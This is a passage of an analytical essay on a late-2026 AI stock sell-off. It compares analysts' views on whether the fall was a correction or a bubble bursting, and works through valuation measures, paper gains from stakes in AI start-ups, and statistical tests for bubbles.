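His September warning deserves more credit than the claim about the low, since an analyst who recommends buying after every fall will eventually be right. He told clients to expect a fall around the midterms, and on 2 November he warned that investors hadn't fully allowed for a Democratic sweep. He was much less accurate about when the fall would end. The S&P 500 dropped another 6% after the close that he identified as the buying opportunity on 5 November.

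20 November may not have been the final low. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Jumped 31% Off Its Low When Jensen Huang Returned*, looked at nine earlier declines of at least 30% in Nvidia's shares. In six of them, the shares fell to a lower low after the first 30% rebound. Nine declines at one company are limited evidence about the whole market, but they are a reason not to treat one day of large gains as the end of a decline.

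### Ives on panic and Münchau on China

On 20 November, the day of the low, Ives called the fall a "panic driven sell-off", as Croucher reported, and blamed a "perfect storm" that included the Democratic victory, the backlash against data centers, Huang's resignation and a Fed that wanted to keep raising rates. Ives believes AI is starting a fourth industrial revolution and that frightened investors were pricing shares as if it might not happen. He advised against selling and saw a chance to buy the likely winners.

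That advice has worked so far, as the Nasdaq Composite rose 6.9% between then and 4 December. But Ives had also seen a "golden buying opportunity" two weeks earlier, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Tech-Crash wie zu Corona* (2026). The Nasdaq then fell another 7% from its 5 November close, and had only just returned to that level by 4 December.

Investors may well have panicked, but a panic can push prices down to a reasonable level as easily as below it. Ives's case also depends on the claim that the companies whose shares he recommends will keep enough of the gains from AI. Krugman and Baker accept that the technology is useful but reject this claim.

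In *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, Münchau (2026) doubted that the Democrats would regulate AI companies as harshly as investors feared. The Obama and Biden administrations had supported US technology, and he saw none of Europe's hostility to technology among the new Democratic lawmakers, though he thought they would be more cautious about data centers. He also thought that China would limit what the Democrats could do. He wrote that AI can't be un-invented any more than the nuclear bomb can, and that Chinese AI companies are only slightly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so crippling Nvidia would threaten US security more than Huang's alleged relationship with a suspected spy.

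This is a good argument that the US government will keep supporting AI. It's a weaker argument for owning AI shares, because competition with China also hurts the companies. That competition is the reason for the export controls that limit Nvidia's sales, and cheap Chinese models are one reason Krugman doubts that American companies will keep their profits. It also has little effect on whether a town council allows a data center.

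Münchau thought the headlines had exaggerated the fall, which he put at 4.8% for the Nasdaq and called "a correction, not a crash". The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November alone, so his figure is probably the change over the whole week, which included the rally of 4 November. The Nasdaq 100 fell about 5%, from a close of 28,409.60 on 30 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026), to about 27,003 during trading on 6 November.

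The Nasdaq Composite was in a correction when measured from its October record, though a 4.8% fall alone wouldn't count as one. Münchau also wrote on 9 November that the market was recovering, but its worst week began seven days later.

He added that the Nasdaq was still up substantially over five years. AI shares had risen by more than 500% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 6 October 2026, according to the market analyst Jim Bianco. An investor who bought at the start would still have more than four times the original stake after a 30% fall. But prices also rise a long way in a bubble, so the size of the rise can't settle whether this was a correction or a bubble bursting.

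### Will the triggers pass?

The sell-off can be a correction even if its trigger lasts, as long as investors have already allowed for it. If a new law permanently cuts a company's profits by 10%, its shares should fall by about 10% once and then stop falling. The optimists' case weakens if a trigger turns out worse than investors assumed, or if it cuts the earnings forecasts that the case depends on.

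Resistance to data centers will probably last. On 3 November, voters in 10 states sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and those complaints will probably grow as companies build more. But a developer who loses in one town can try another, and President Trump can veto a national law until January 2029.

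Yardeni gave two reasons why limits might do little harm. Shortages of labor and materials had already slowed construction, so he doubted that it would slow much more. He also argued in *Gridlock Won & Markets Cheer* (Yardeni, 2026) that if Democrats did slow it, hyperscalers would have higher profits and more free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure). Baker made a similar point about the hyperscalers. But if Microsoft cancels $10 billion of servers, it keeps the cash and its suppliers lose $10 billion in sales. The second reason therefore applies to Microsoft and Amazon but not to Nvidia or the neoclouds.

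Of the sell-off's triggers, export controls pose the biggest problem for Yardeni's argument, because they could reduce earnings directly. News came in mid-November that the US government was tightening its controls because of the allegations about indirect sales to China. Some of the allegations involved Chinese customers remotely using chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. On 21 November, Yardeni acknowledged that weaker demand could depress chip prices, which would then slow chipmakers' earnings growth or even reduce their earnings. Baker predicted something similar for Nvidia.

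Export controls can be temporary. The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but agreed to allow them again that July. A quick reversal looks less likely while Congress is investigating the company. Nvidia would lose less if other customers were waiting for the chips it could no longer sell in Asia, though it might have to lower the price.

In early December, investors expected about three quarter-point interest rate rises over the next twelve months, starting on 9 December. Yardeni himself wanted two. Croucher argued that a crisis at one company couldn't explain why the whole market had fallen, and pointed to higher rates and ten-year government bond yields of nearly 5%.

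The optimists' best answer is that traders already expect these rate rises, so share prices should reflect them and only a surprise should move prices much. Rates could rise by more or less than expected. Falling gasoline prices may bring inflation down from 3.7%, but one Fed governor, Christopher Waller, had suggested a half-point rise in December. Weak employment would also give the Fed a reason to wait, and US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November. Yardeni blamed a shortage of workers. If he's wrong and employers are cutting back, rates may rise less, but his confidence that no recession is coming will look misplaced.

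Huang's absence from Nvidia is the only trigger that has clearly ended, so it offers a rough test of whether passing shocks caused the fall. Huang returned after 11 days, and Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day, their biggest daily gain in 23 years, according to *Huanging On To The Bucking Bull* (Yardeni, 2026). That more than made up for the 23% they had lost the week before, since a share that had fallen from $100 to $77 would have climbed back to about $101.

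If Huang's absence had been the main problem, the shares should have stayed near that level. By 4 December they had lost about two-thirds of the gain, which would put the same share at about $85. Yardeni blamed the export controls and the congressional investigations. Nvidia had also delayed its quarterly report, citing an investigation by its own board. Huang's return did not settle the worry about Nvidia's support for cloud start-ups either, since the company now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about that support.

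## Views between the two

Krugman expected a collapse and Yardeni a quick recovery. Some investors and journalists expected AI companies to struggle but didn't expect the boom to end, and others said they couldn't tell.

Healthy profits didn't reassure everyone in this group. On 18 November Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, warned that strong demand, heavy capital expenditure and growing earnings didn't show that the danger had passed. These had reassured investors in much the same way early in the dot-com bust, according to 金融界's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026). That week Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, Croucher noted, but its shares still lost 23%.

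### A fading enthusiasm for AI

In early November, Financial Times columnist Katie Martin argued in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* (Martin, 2026) that any reasonable person could see signs that the market rally couldn't last. Two weeks later, in a Financial Times column that Al Bayan republished in Arabic on 21 November, she described a fever that had begun to recede.

Martin traced the change of mood to the summer, when memory chip shares collapsed in Asia. Since then, she wrote, bond investors had tired of doubtful technology debt, the American public of giant data centers nearby, and fund managers of weak governance at Nvidia. This list is less hopeful than Ives's "perfect storm" because AI companies need something from each group. They can wait for a scandal to pass, but they need loans and permits to build.

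She also pointed out that the S&P 500 had gained only 5% in 2026, which would make it one of the weaker years of the past twenty. Her figure evidently predates the fall of 20 November, which cut the gain to about 1%. By 4 December the gain had recovered to about 7%. That is disappointing by recent standards, though many investors would accept it in a year when a bubble was said to be bursting.

Her most original point concerns where the money for US shares comes from. Oil exporters have long put much of their dollar income into US government bonds. Martin described a similar loop for chips:

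1. US hyperscalers buy chips for their data centers.
2. Much of the money goes to chipmaking countries such as South Korea and Taiwan.
3. Investors there put a large part of it into US shares.
4. Higher share prices help AI companies pay for more data centers, and so for more chips.

South Korea's trade surplus in chips alone is close to $250 billion this year, according to Deutsche Bank figures that Martin cited. If hyperscalers bought fewer chips, Asian investors would have less money to buy US shares just as those shares' prospects worsened.

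The last step in the loop is the weakest, because someone who buys an existing Amazon share pays the previous owner, not Amazon. A high share price helps Amazon only indirectly, for example by letting it pay staff in shares or sell new ones on good terms. The Korean surplus is also small next to a US stock market worth about $75 trillion. So the loop could make a fall worse, but it probably can't explain most of the rise.

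Martin also reported a worry from Jan Hatzius, chief economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, who is optimistic about what AI will do for the economy. Companies are building a huge stock of data centers and chips, and once they have enough, investment will stop growing and might fall. Hatzius didn't expect this in 2027, though he admitted that the timing was uncertain.

Spending on computing capacity could fall even if AI succeeds. Suppose a company wants $600 billion of capacity and builds $150 billion a year. After four years it has what it wants, and from then on it only replaces what wears out.

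- If everything lasts six years, replacement costs an average of $100 billion a year, and spending falls by a third.
- If everything lasts twenty years, replacement costs $30 billion a year, and spending falls by 80%.

Krugman treats the short life of AI chips as a problem, because their owners have little time to earn back what they paid. But it also protects Nvidia's sales, since customers have to keep buying chips to maintain their capacity.

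Vincent Mortier, chief investment officer of the asset manager Amundi, had similar doubts. He told Martin that making money from AI would get harder and that high valuations would be difficult to justify, so he preferred companies that use AI, in fields such as robotics and pharmaceuticals. Those companies would benefit if AI became a cheap commodity, at the expense of the companies selling it. Martin expected something similar. In her account, exciting technologies go through a period of excess and a quiet sorting of winners from losers before they become ordinary goods. Her tone is much milder than Krugman's, but the result could be much the same for shareholders in an AI company that sells an ordinary good.

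Hank Smith, head of investment strategy at Haverford Trust, told NPR that this sell-off wouldn't reverse as quickly as earlier ones and that AI could stay "out of favor" through 2027. By 4 December the S&P 500 had regained about 43% of its loss and the Nasdaq Composite just under a third. That was a faster start than Smith seemed to expect, but the technology shares he was talking about recovered less.

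In a slow recovery, investors' returns would depend heavily on when they bought. If the Nasdaq Composite returned to its October record only at the end of 2027, someone who bought at the record would have earned only dividends in almost 15 months, while someone who bought on 4 December would have made 14%. Smith would be right about the recovery, and Yardeni's advice to buy after the fall would still have worked.

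### Furman's reasons for not judging

Jason Furman told Krugman and Bernstein that his view on whether AI was a bubble changed from day to day. He wouldn't be surprised if it was, partly because customers can switch so easily between models, but he was "too humble to believe any of my analysis or act on it".

One was his mistaken call of a Tesla bubble. That mistake is a good reason to be careful about betting on one's own opinion, but it tells us less about AI. People remember Tesla because its skeptics were proved wrong. Anyone who doubted WorldCom in 1999 was right and would have learned the opposite lesson.

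Furman called his other reason "small probabilities of infinity", meaning that Anthropic doesn't need a very high chance of "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation. This can be understood as an expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

Landymore (2026) reported in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion after its share offering. If success would make the company worth $50 trillion, about two-thirds of the value of all US shares in early November, and failure would make it worth nothing, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the price (0.03 × $50 trillion = $1.5 trillion). If success would make it worth only $10 trillion, the chance has to be 15%.

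| Chance of success | Expected value if success is worth $50 trillion | Expected value if success is worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 3% | $1.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 10% | $5 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 15% | $7.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

Nobody can measure this probability, because no company has ever taken over everything and so there is no record to estimate it from. With a payoff of $50 trillion, an investor who puts the chance at 1% should think Anthropic's shares cost three times what they are worth, while one who puts it at 10% should think they cost less than a third of what they are worth. If Anthropic later failed, that wouldn't show which investor was right, since both thought failure was by far the most likely outcome.

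The longer the payoff takes, the higher the chance of success has to be. If the $50 trillion takes ten years to arrive and investors want a return of 10% a year, it's worth about $19 trillion today, so the chance has to be nearly 8%.

This argument also has limits. At most one company can take over everything, so the candidates' chances can't add up to more than 100%. It is fairly easy to give Anthropic a 3% chance, but harder to give every AI company with a high share price a large enough chance to justify that price. SpaceX, for example, has predicted that it could eventually make $26.5 trillion in AI sales, more than China's GDP, according to Landymore. A government might also tax, break up or nationalize a company that became so powerful, and its shareholders then wouldn't get the $50 trillion.

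"Infinity" should not be taken literally. If the payoff were infinite, any chance of it above zero would justify any price, and no share could be in a bubble.

Still, I think the most useful consequence of Furman's argument is about crashes.

If the chance of success is 3%, $1.5 trillion is a fair price for the shares, even though they have a 97% chance of becoming worthless. A collapse in the price wouldn't show that the buyers were foolish.

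Furman keeps nearly all his financial assets in a global index fund, and he said this implied that AI wasn't a bubble. But someone with no opinion would also choose such a fund, because it holds companies in proportion to their market value. It wouldn't protect him if AI shares fell, since US shares make up 64% of the global index that Martin cited.

James Mackintosh, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, didn't think price falls could settle the question either. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compares the falls of several technology shares in 2000 and 2026. Intel, for instance, fell 60% from its high in 2000 and 64% in 2026. He thought the two sell-offs were remarkably alike, and that a reader couldn't tell from these figures alone which one was a burst bubble.

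### Would slower spending prolong the boom?

Some investors hoped AI companies would spend less. "A slowdown in AI spending will extend the cycle over a longer time period," Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners told Reuters, as Croucher reported. He thought a slowdown could also leave the hyperscalers with more cash.

Yardeni, a Wall Street veteran, had made the same argument in Fortune three weeks before the November low. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that he saw financial, physical and political limits on AI spending, such as cautious lenders, electricity shortages and local opposition. He called these limits "healthy for the durability of the AI boom!" He reasoned that if money is harder to get, companies will use it more carefully and are less likely to build too much.

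The consultancy Oxford Economics added that slower construction would reduce demand for chips and other components, which would ease inflation and some of the pressure on long-term interest rates. This would help AI companies too, since higher rates were among the triggers of the sell-off.

Going slower also gives companies time to find out how much demand there is. Ma reported that five hyperscalers are projected to invest $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, or $4 trillion in total. If it took two years to become clear that demand was disappointing, they would already have spent $2 trillion. At half the pace, they would have spent $1 trillion and could cancel the rest.

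A company can't easily slow down alone, because its rivals might take its customers. Limits that affect all of them at once avoid this problem, which supports Yardeni's view.

But a longer boom isn't necessarily better for shareholders. If the five companies spread the same $4 trillion over eight years instead of four, their suppliers would eventually receive as much money, but only half as much each year. At an interest rate of 5%, the slower payments are worth about $3.2 trillion today, only 9% less than the $3.5 trillion for the faster ones. But an investor who values suppliers at a fixed multiple of next year's earnings might mark them down by far more, because next year's sales to these customers would halve. So Nvidia's shares could fall a long way even if Saperstein is right that slower spending extends the cycle.

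The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) warned that the longer the investment surge and its financial engineering continue, the worse the damage is likely to be when they end. Baker says much the same about bubbles in general. This contradicts Saperstein less than it seems to. The damage depends on how much money companies waste, and if they spend at half the pace for twice as long, they waste just as much unless they use the extra time to drop bad projects.

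### Is "healthy discipline" a separate view?

Croucher wrote in Newsweek that the sell-off could give the industry the discipline it needed. "What is bad for AI's investors is not necessarily bad for AI," he wrote. He cited the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when many companies that built networks went bankrupt but demand eventually caught up with what they had built.

Yardeni and Croucher both welcome discipline but expect different outcomes. Yardeni thinks that hyperscalers will keep borrowing and spending, and that further worries about AI "could set up buying opportunities". This gives him another reason to see the sell-off as a correction. Croucher thinks the technology can thrive even as many of the companies paying for it falter. Krugman and Bernstein could accept Croucher's view without changing their own, since neither expects AI itself to fail.

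So "healthy discipline" is mostly a milder version of one side or the other, depending on who is expected to lose money. Its one distinct claim is that a slowdown now would prevent a worse crash later. Optimists don't need this claim, because they think most of the spending will pay off anyway. Baker would also welcome a slowdown, but as the end of the bubble rather than a way to keep the boom going.

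The claim can also be tested. If discipline is working, weak projects should lose their funding while strong companies can still borrow, and the hyperscalers' free cash flow should recover without a collapse in construction. Croucher suggested watching spending plans, free cash flow and credit spreads (the extra interest borrowers pay over government bond rates). He warned that the damage would be much deeper if falling share prices led to a credit problem.

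In late October, lenders seemed to have become more selective. Microsoft raised $25 billion from bonds in a single week, while borrowing costs for neoclouds soared, according to Ma. But Alphabet's free cash flow was sinking further below zero, and both Alphabet and Amazon were still pressing ahead with huge spending plans.

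## Were AI shares too expensive for the profits expected?

Two common measures led to opposite conclusions. American shares cost more in October, relative to the size of the US economy, than at the peak of the dot-com boom. But relative to analysts' profit forecasts, they cost less than at that peak, and by 20 November they were cheaper than at any time since 2022. Both measures cover the whole market, but Krugman noted that AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 just before the sell-off, so any judgment about the index is largely about AI.

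The measures conflict because forecast profits had become very large relative to the economy. People can reasonably call the shares cheap or very expensive, depending on whether they expect those profits to arrive and last.

### Shares compared with the economy

The Buffett indicator, named after the investor Warren Buffett, is the total market value of US shares divided by US GDP. The reasoning, Tully (2026) explained in Fortune, is that share values can't outgrow the businesses behind them over the long term, and GDP reflects the growth of those businesses.

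Krugman's figures stop before October, so the values here for the October peak and the November low are estimates. US shares were worth about $75 trillion on 4 November. If their total value moved in line with the S&P 500, it was about $76 trillion at the peak and $67 trillion at the low. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR, 2026), a blog post listing signs of a bubble, put GDP at nearly $32 trillion a year in the first quarter. That gives an indicator of about 240% at the peak and 210% at the low, both slightly too high because GDP will have grown since the spring. GuruFocus' *Buffett Indicator* (2026) put the indicator at 234.3% on 17 July.

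The indicator's dot-com peak was 175%, in March 2000, according to Kailash Capital Research figures reported by Fortune (2025). After the November sell-off, the S&P 500 would still have had to fall about another 17% from its low to bring the indicator down to that level.

The indicator has been a poor guide to timing. By Kailash's figures, it had already reached 230% in November 2024, when the S&P 500 was about 5,970. Anyone who sold then missed a 31% rise to the October record, and even at the November 2026 low the index was almost 16% higher than when they sold.

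It also leaves out two things that affect what shares are worth. One is profit earned abroad. When Apple sells a phone in Germany, the profit supports Apple's share price, but little of the sale appears in US GDP. Siblis Research's *Market cap to GNI (GDP) ratios by country* therefore divides by national income, which includes net income from abroad, and notes that Buffett's original version did the same. This changes little for the United States, because foreigners also earn large sums in America and national income includes only the difference, so a company that earns half its profit overseas will still look expensive relative to the American economy.

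The other omission is profit margins. If companies keep 12 cents of each dollar of sales as profit instead of 8, their shares should be worth more even if GDP is the same. FactSet, a financial data company, found that S&P 500 companies' net profit margin in the second quarter of 2026 was the highest in more than 15 years.

### Shares compared with forecast profits

The forward P/E accounts for margins and foreign profits because analysts forecast all of a company's earnings, wherever it makes them. The S&P 500's forward P/E was 22.0 at the end of 2025, according to FactSet, and 19.5 in early September, according to its *Earnings Insight* (2026).

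The S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio fell in 2026 even as share prices rose. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reported Yardeni Research's calculation that forecast earnings rose 31% between the start of the year and 21 October, while the index gained 13.3%. That implies a forward P/E of about 19 around the October peak.

By 5 November, the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio was 17.7, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026). This was below the ten-year average of 19.1 but slightly above the fifteen-year average of 17.6. On 20 November the ratio was 16.4, according to Yardeni (2026) in *A Bull-Market Correction Or A Tech-Wreck Bear Market?*. He normally expects it to stay between 17 and 20. At the dot-com peak it was 24.4, according to Butters (2024) in *Highest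 Forward 12-Month P/E Ratio For the S&P 500*.

The two measures are connected by simple arithmetic:

market value ÷ GDP = (market value ÷ profits) × (profits ÷ GDP)

The Buffett indicator is therefore roughly the P/E multiplied by profits as a share of GDP. Dividing the indicator by the P/E gives the share of GDP that analysts expected profits to be.

| | March 2000 | 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
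|---|---|---|---|
| Buffett indicator | 175% | about 240% | about 210% |
| S&P 500 forward P/E | 24.4 | about 19 | 16.4 |
| Implied forecast profits as a share of GDP | about 7% | about 13% | about 13% |

The last row is approximate because it applies the S&P 500's multiple to all US shares, but the difference is too big for that to matter much. Investors paid a very high multiple of profits in 2000, when profits were at an ordinary level. The multiple in 2026 was ordinary, but it was applied to forecast profits that were nearly twice as large relative to the economy.

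### If the forecasts are wrong

An index of 6,910 at 16.4 times forecast earnings implies earnings of about $421 a share. If analysts cut that forecast by 20%, to $337, and investors still paid 16.4 times earnings, the index would fall to about 5,530. If the index instead stayed at 6,910, the forward P/E would rise to 20.5 and the market would look expensive again.

| Forecast earnings per share | Index at a P/E of 14 | At 16.4 | At 19 |
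|---|---|---|---|
| $421 (unchanged) | 5,900 | 6,910 | 8,010 |
| $379 (10% lower) | 5,310 | 6,220 | 7,210 |
| $337 (20% lower) | 4,720 | 5,530 | 6,400 |

If profit forecasts were 20% lower, the index would stay below its November low even if its ratio of price to expected profits returned to October's level.

Past forecasts give some idea of how likely a cut that large is. Butters (2025), in *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?*, compared earnings forecasts made at the start of each year from 2000 to 2024 with the final results and found that analysts were too optimistic by 6.2% on average. An error of that size would raise the November P/E from 16.4 to only about 17.5. The average error was 0.9% in 21 of the 25 years, but more than 25% in the other four, which included the dot-com bust. The forward P/E is therefore a good guide in most years, but it fails in years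 of large forecast errors, when investors most need it.

More recently, analysts have underestimated profits. In February they expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by 11.1% in the first quarter, but earnings grew by 28.4%, according to Axios' *Strong corporate earnings may not be what they appear* (2026). Their forecasts have since moved closer to actual results. In the third quarter, earnings were beating estimates by only 2.7%, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

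Nvidia is the extreme case, with a forward P/E of 8.1 on 20 November. Yardeni said that was low enough for a company that still just made gaming chips. Nvidia was then worth $3.02 trillion, which implies forecast profits of about $373 billion over the next year. On the same forecasts, its P/E would have been about 15 in early October, when it was worth about $5.6 trillion.

Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion at an annual rate. The forecast profit of $373 billion would be 80% of that, more than any chipmaker could expect to keep after paying its manufacturers, staff and taxes, so the forecast depends on sales growing. If Nvidia keeps 60% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $620 billion, a third more than its present rate. That is plausible after the past year's growth, but it requires customers to keep raising their spending.

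Nvidia's share price also left a lot of room for disappointing profits. With no growth and the same 60% margin, the company would earn $278 billion and its shares would cost about 11 times that. Its forecast profits could have halved before its shares became as expensive, relative to profits, as the S&P 500 as a whole.

A low P/E like Nvidia's is a poor sign of value in industries with booms and busts. Investors tend to mark down the shares before analysts cut their profit forecasts, so the ratio is often lowest just before profits drop. The same caution applies to the whole chip industry, whose forward P/E Yardeni put at 9.4 on the same day.

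### Why a fair price can fall when nothing about AI changes

Neither measure includes interest rates. A standard formula for the value of a share does:

price = earnings / (r − g)

Here *earnings* means next year's earnings per share, *r* is the yearly return investors require for holding the share, and *g* is the yearly rate at which earnings grow, forever. *r* depends partly on the return on safe government bonds and partly on how risky investors think the share is.

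Take a company that will earn $10 a share next year, with earnings that grow by 5% a year. If investors require 9%, a fair price is $10 ÷ 0.04 = $250. If they require 10%, it is $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200. The company's products, customers and prospects are exactly the same, but the share is worth 20% less. The effect is larger for companies with faster growth:

| Yearly earnings growth (g) | Fair P/E if r = 9% | Fair P/E if r = 10% | Change in price |
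|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 | 10.0 | −10% |
| 3% | 16.7 | 14.3 | −14% |
| 5% | 25.0 | 20.0 | −20% |
| 7% | 50.0 | 33.3 | −33% |

The formula is crude because it assumes that growth never changes, breaks down if *g* is as high as *r*, and treats all earnings as cash that shareholders could receive. Hyperscalers spend much of that cash on data centers, so the formula overstates the value of their shares. But it helps interpret the sell-off. The S&P 500's forward P/E fell from about 19 to 16.4, so the gap between *r* and *g* widened from about 5.3% to 6.1%. Investors may have required a return 0.8 percentage points higher, expected growth 0.8 points lower, or some of each, but the price alone can't show which.

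Yardeni noted that the equal-weight S&P 500 held up well after the first plunge. If higher interest rates had been the main cause, most shares should have fallen, though not equally. It seems more likely that investors had lowered their hopes for AI companies in particular, or had decided that those companies were riskier. The much broader selling on 19 November fits better with a general rise in the returns investors required.

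The formula can also be used to work out the growth rate implied by a share price. At 8.1 times earnings, Nvidia's *r* − *g* was about 12.3%. For an investor who required a 10% return, that price made sense if Nvidia's profits shrank by a little over 2% a year, forever, after reaching $373 billion. On 20 November, investors expected Nvidia's profits to last a long time, but they were not pricing in endless growth.

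### Krugman's two possible justifications

Krugman considered whether such a high Buffett indicator could be justified by faster productivity growth, which would make future GDP much larger, or by a shift of income from workers to profits.

He found little sign of the first so far. US productivity growth is running only slightly above its 20-year average, though he allowed that large gains might still come. There are decent reasons to wait for them. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of evidence on the AI bubble, cites experiments in which AI helped people write faster and handle more customer queries. It also describes the "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on reorganizing their work and only later produce more. Early productivity figures can then understate a technology's value, but they can look the same if the gains never come.

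If share prices stood still, GDP would have to grow by 37% to bring the ratio of stock market value to GDP down from 240% to its dot-com peak of 175%. That would take about six and a half years at 5% annual growth, including inflation, or about four years at 8%, which would be an extraordinary boom. Shareholders would earn only dividends in the meantime, and the market would still be as expensive as it was in March 2000.

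Faster growth can also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer tend to save less and borrow more. Higher rates raise the return that investors require, which can cancel out the reason to pay more for shares. If AI raises both growth and the required return by one percentage point, the gap between them (*r* − *g*) stays the same and so does the fair price.

The second justification has more support in current data. Krugman reports that workers' share of national income has fallen substantially, and he expects AI to push it lower because the technology needs so much capital. Profit margins are correspondingly high, with FactSet's third-quarter figure just below the second quarter's record.

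A small fall in workers' share of income can raise profits a lot. If that share falls by two percentage points and all of the money goes to companies whose profits were 12% of total income, profits rise by a sixth. But this is a one-time increase, which can't keep profits growing faster for decades because their share of income is limited. Some of the income that workers lose also goes to lenders and landlords instead of shareholders, and the extra profits wouldn't necessarily go to AI companies.

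I find the profit share the more convincing of the two, partly because it has already moved. It also matters more, because forecast profits of 13% of GDP depend on margins staying near their highest level in years.

### How much of the profit was on paper?

Some of the profits that companies reported in 2026 came from increases in the value of shares they still owned. An American accounting rule from 2016 requires companies to count changes in the value of many of their shareholdings as profit or loss. When an AI start-up raises money at a higher valuation, its corporate investors mark up their stakes and report higher profits.

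Acadian's *Waiter, there's a P in my E* points out that Amazon's first-quarter net income of $30.3 billion included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic. FactSet reported that in the second quarter Alphabet had a gain of $98 billion, largely on SpaceX, and Amazon had one of $53.4 billion. It put earnings growth for S&P 500 companies at 47.4%, or 28.8% without Alphabet and Amazon. The lower figure also excludes the two companies' ordinary profits, so it only approximates growth without paper gains.

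Baolian Wang estimated in *The $69 Billion Mirage*, a newsletter post from June, that paper gains inflated S&P 500 earnings by 12% in the first quarter. The estimate has been widely repeated. Wang added up "other income" at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, which came to $69.2 billion, and divided it by $575 billion, one-fourth of the index's projected yearly earnings of $2.3 trillion. He warned that some of his totals were illustrative.

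Other analysts put the effect at about half that size. Tajinder Dhillon (2026), of the data provider LSEG, removed only the gains on Anthropic. Goldman Sachs strategists, as reported by Interactive Brokers, removed one-off items generally, including a large tax benefit at Meta. Yardeni QuickTakes' *MTM & Chips' Profit Margin Distorting S&P 500 Earnings* removed Alphabet's and Amazon's investment gains and Meta's tax benefit. The last column of the table is calculated from the two growth rates, except for Wang's figure, which is his own.

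| Estimate for the first quarter | Growth as reported | Growth without the gains | Gains as a share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Dhillon | 29.4% | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% | 16% | 7% |
| Yardeni QuickTakes | 19.0% | 10.6% | 7% |

Most of the gap between Wang and the others has a simple explanation. "Other income" is a figure before tax, while the index's earnings are after tax. He also included Nvidia, whose investment gains FactSet left out of its growth figures for the following quarter, according to Axios' *Big earnings failed to answer the big AI questions* (2026). His method can be adjusted for both:

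- Alphabet's gain of $37.7 billion and Amazon's of $16.8 billion add up to $54.5 billion.
- After tax at 21%, that is about $43 billion.
- $43 billion ÷ $575 billion = 7.5%.

So 12% is too high, and 6–7% is a better estimate. Even so, Owen Lamont of the asset manager Acadian repeated Wang's $69 billion, and the blog DSHR used the 12% to raise an already alarming valuation. DSHR started from a calculation by the brokerage Panmure Liberum, which uses the cyclically adjusted P/E (CAPE), the price of shares divided by their average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. CAPE was 41.0, close to the 44.2 of 2000. Panmure Liberum thought earnings were also in a bubble, and correcting for this raised the figure to 67.6. DSHR then added 12% to get 75.7. But if earnings are above trend partly because of paper gains, the first correction already accounts for those gains, and the extra 12% counts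 them twice.

Paper gains probably don't make the forward P/E of 16.4 look much too low. Most analysts who cover Alphabet and Amazon forecast earnings under accounting rules that include such gains, according to FactSet, but to forecast the gains they would have to predict next year's valuation of Anthropic or SpaceX, and few seem to try. Second-quarter earnings beat forecasts by 29.2%, but by only 10.9% without Alphabet and Amazon, so analysts had clearly not expected most of the gains. Some versions of the forward P/E blend this year's estimates with next year's, which includes some of 2026's gains, but by late November the current year counts for very little. P/Es that use past earnings are more distorted.

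The gains also create a loop, which Hera Hyeonseo Lee describes in ProMarket. Technology companies invest in AI start-ups, and when the start-ups' valuations rise, the technology companies become more valuable too and can invest more. Lamont adds that shareholders may pay more for the technology companies' shares because of the resulting profits. He cites research on insurance companies that found investors overreact to this kind of gain.

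Stakes in other companies can also lower reported profits when share prices fall. Amazon's reported earnings rose in 2021 when the electric-truck maker Rivian, in which it held a stake, went public, and were hurt in 2022 when the market fell. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a drop in their price during a quarter would cut the reported profits of Amazon and Alphabet even if both sold more computing power than ever.

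### Can a statistical test find a bubble?

Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of prices, which avoids forecasting profits. Wang and Chen reviewed the main methods in May 2026.

The best-known **explosive-growth tests** are SADF and GSADF, two versions of a test that economists applied to the Nasdaq's rise in the 1990s. A price's level is normally little help in predicting its next change, but in an explosive market, the price rises faster the higher it gets. The tests look for this pattern by comparing each price change with the level before it, over many overlapping periods. GSADF varies both the start and the end of the period, so it can detect several bubbles in one series.

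The log-periodic power law (LPPL) model is used to identify prices that rise faster than exponentially, with swings that come closer together as a possible crash approaches. It is hard to fit reliably and can give false alarms. A newer version adds a measure of hype from news and other text, but a model trained on past bubbles may miss a different kind.

One way to test for a bubble is to estimate a share's fair value from its future cash flows and track the gap between that value and the price. A gap that persists and grows suggests a bubble. However, the estimate depends on forecasts, and small changes in assumed margins or market share can change it substantially.

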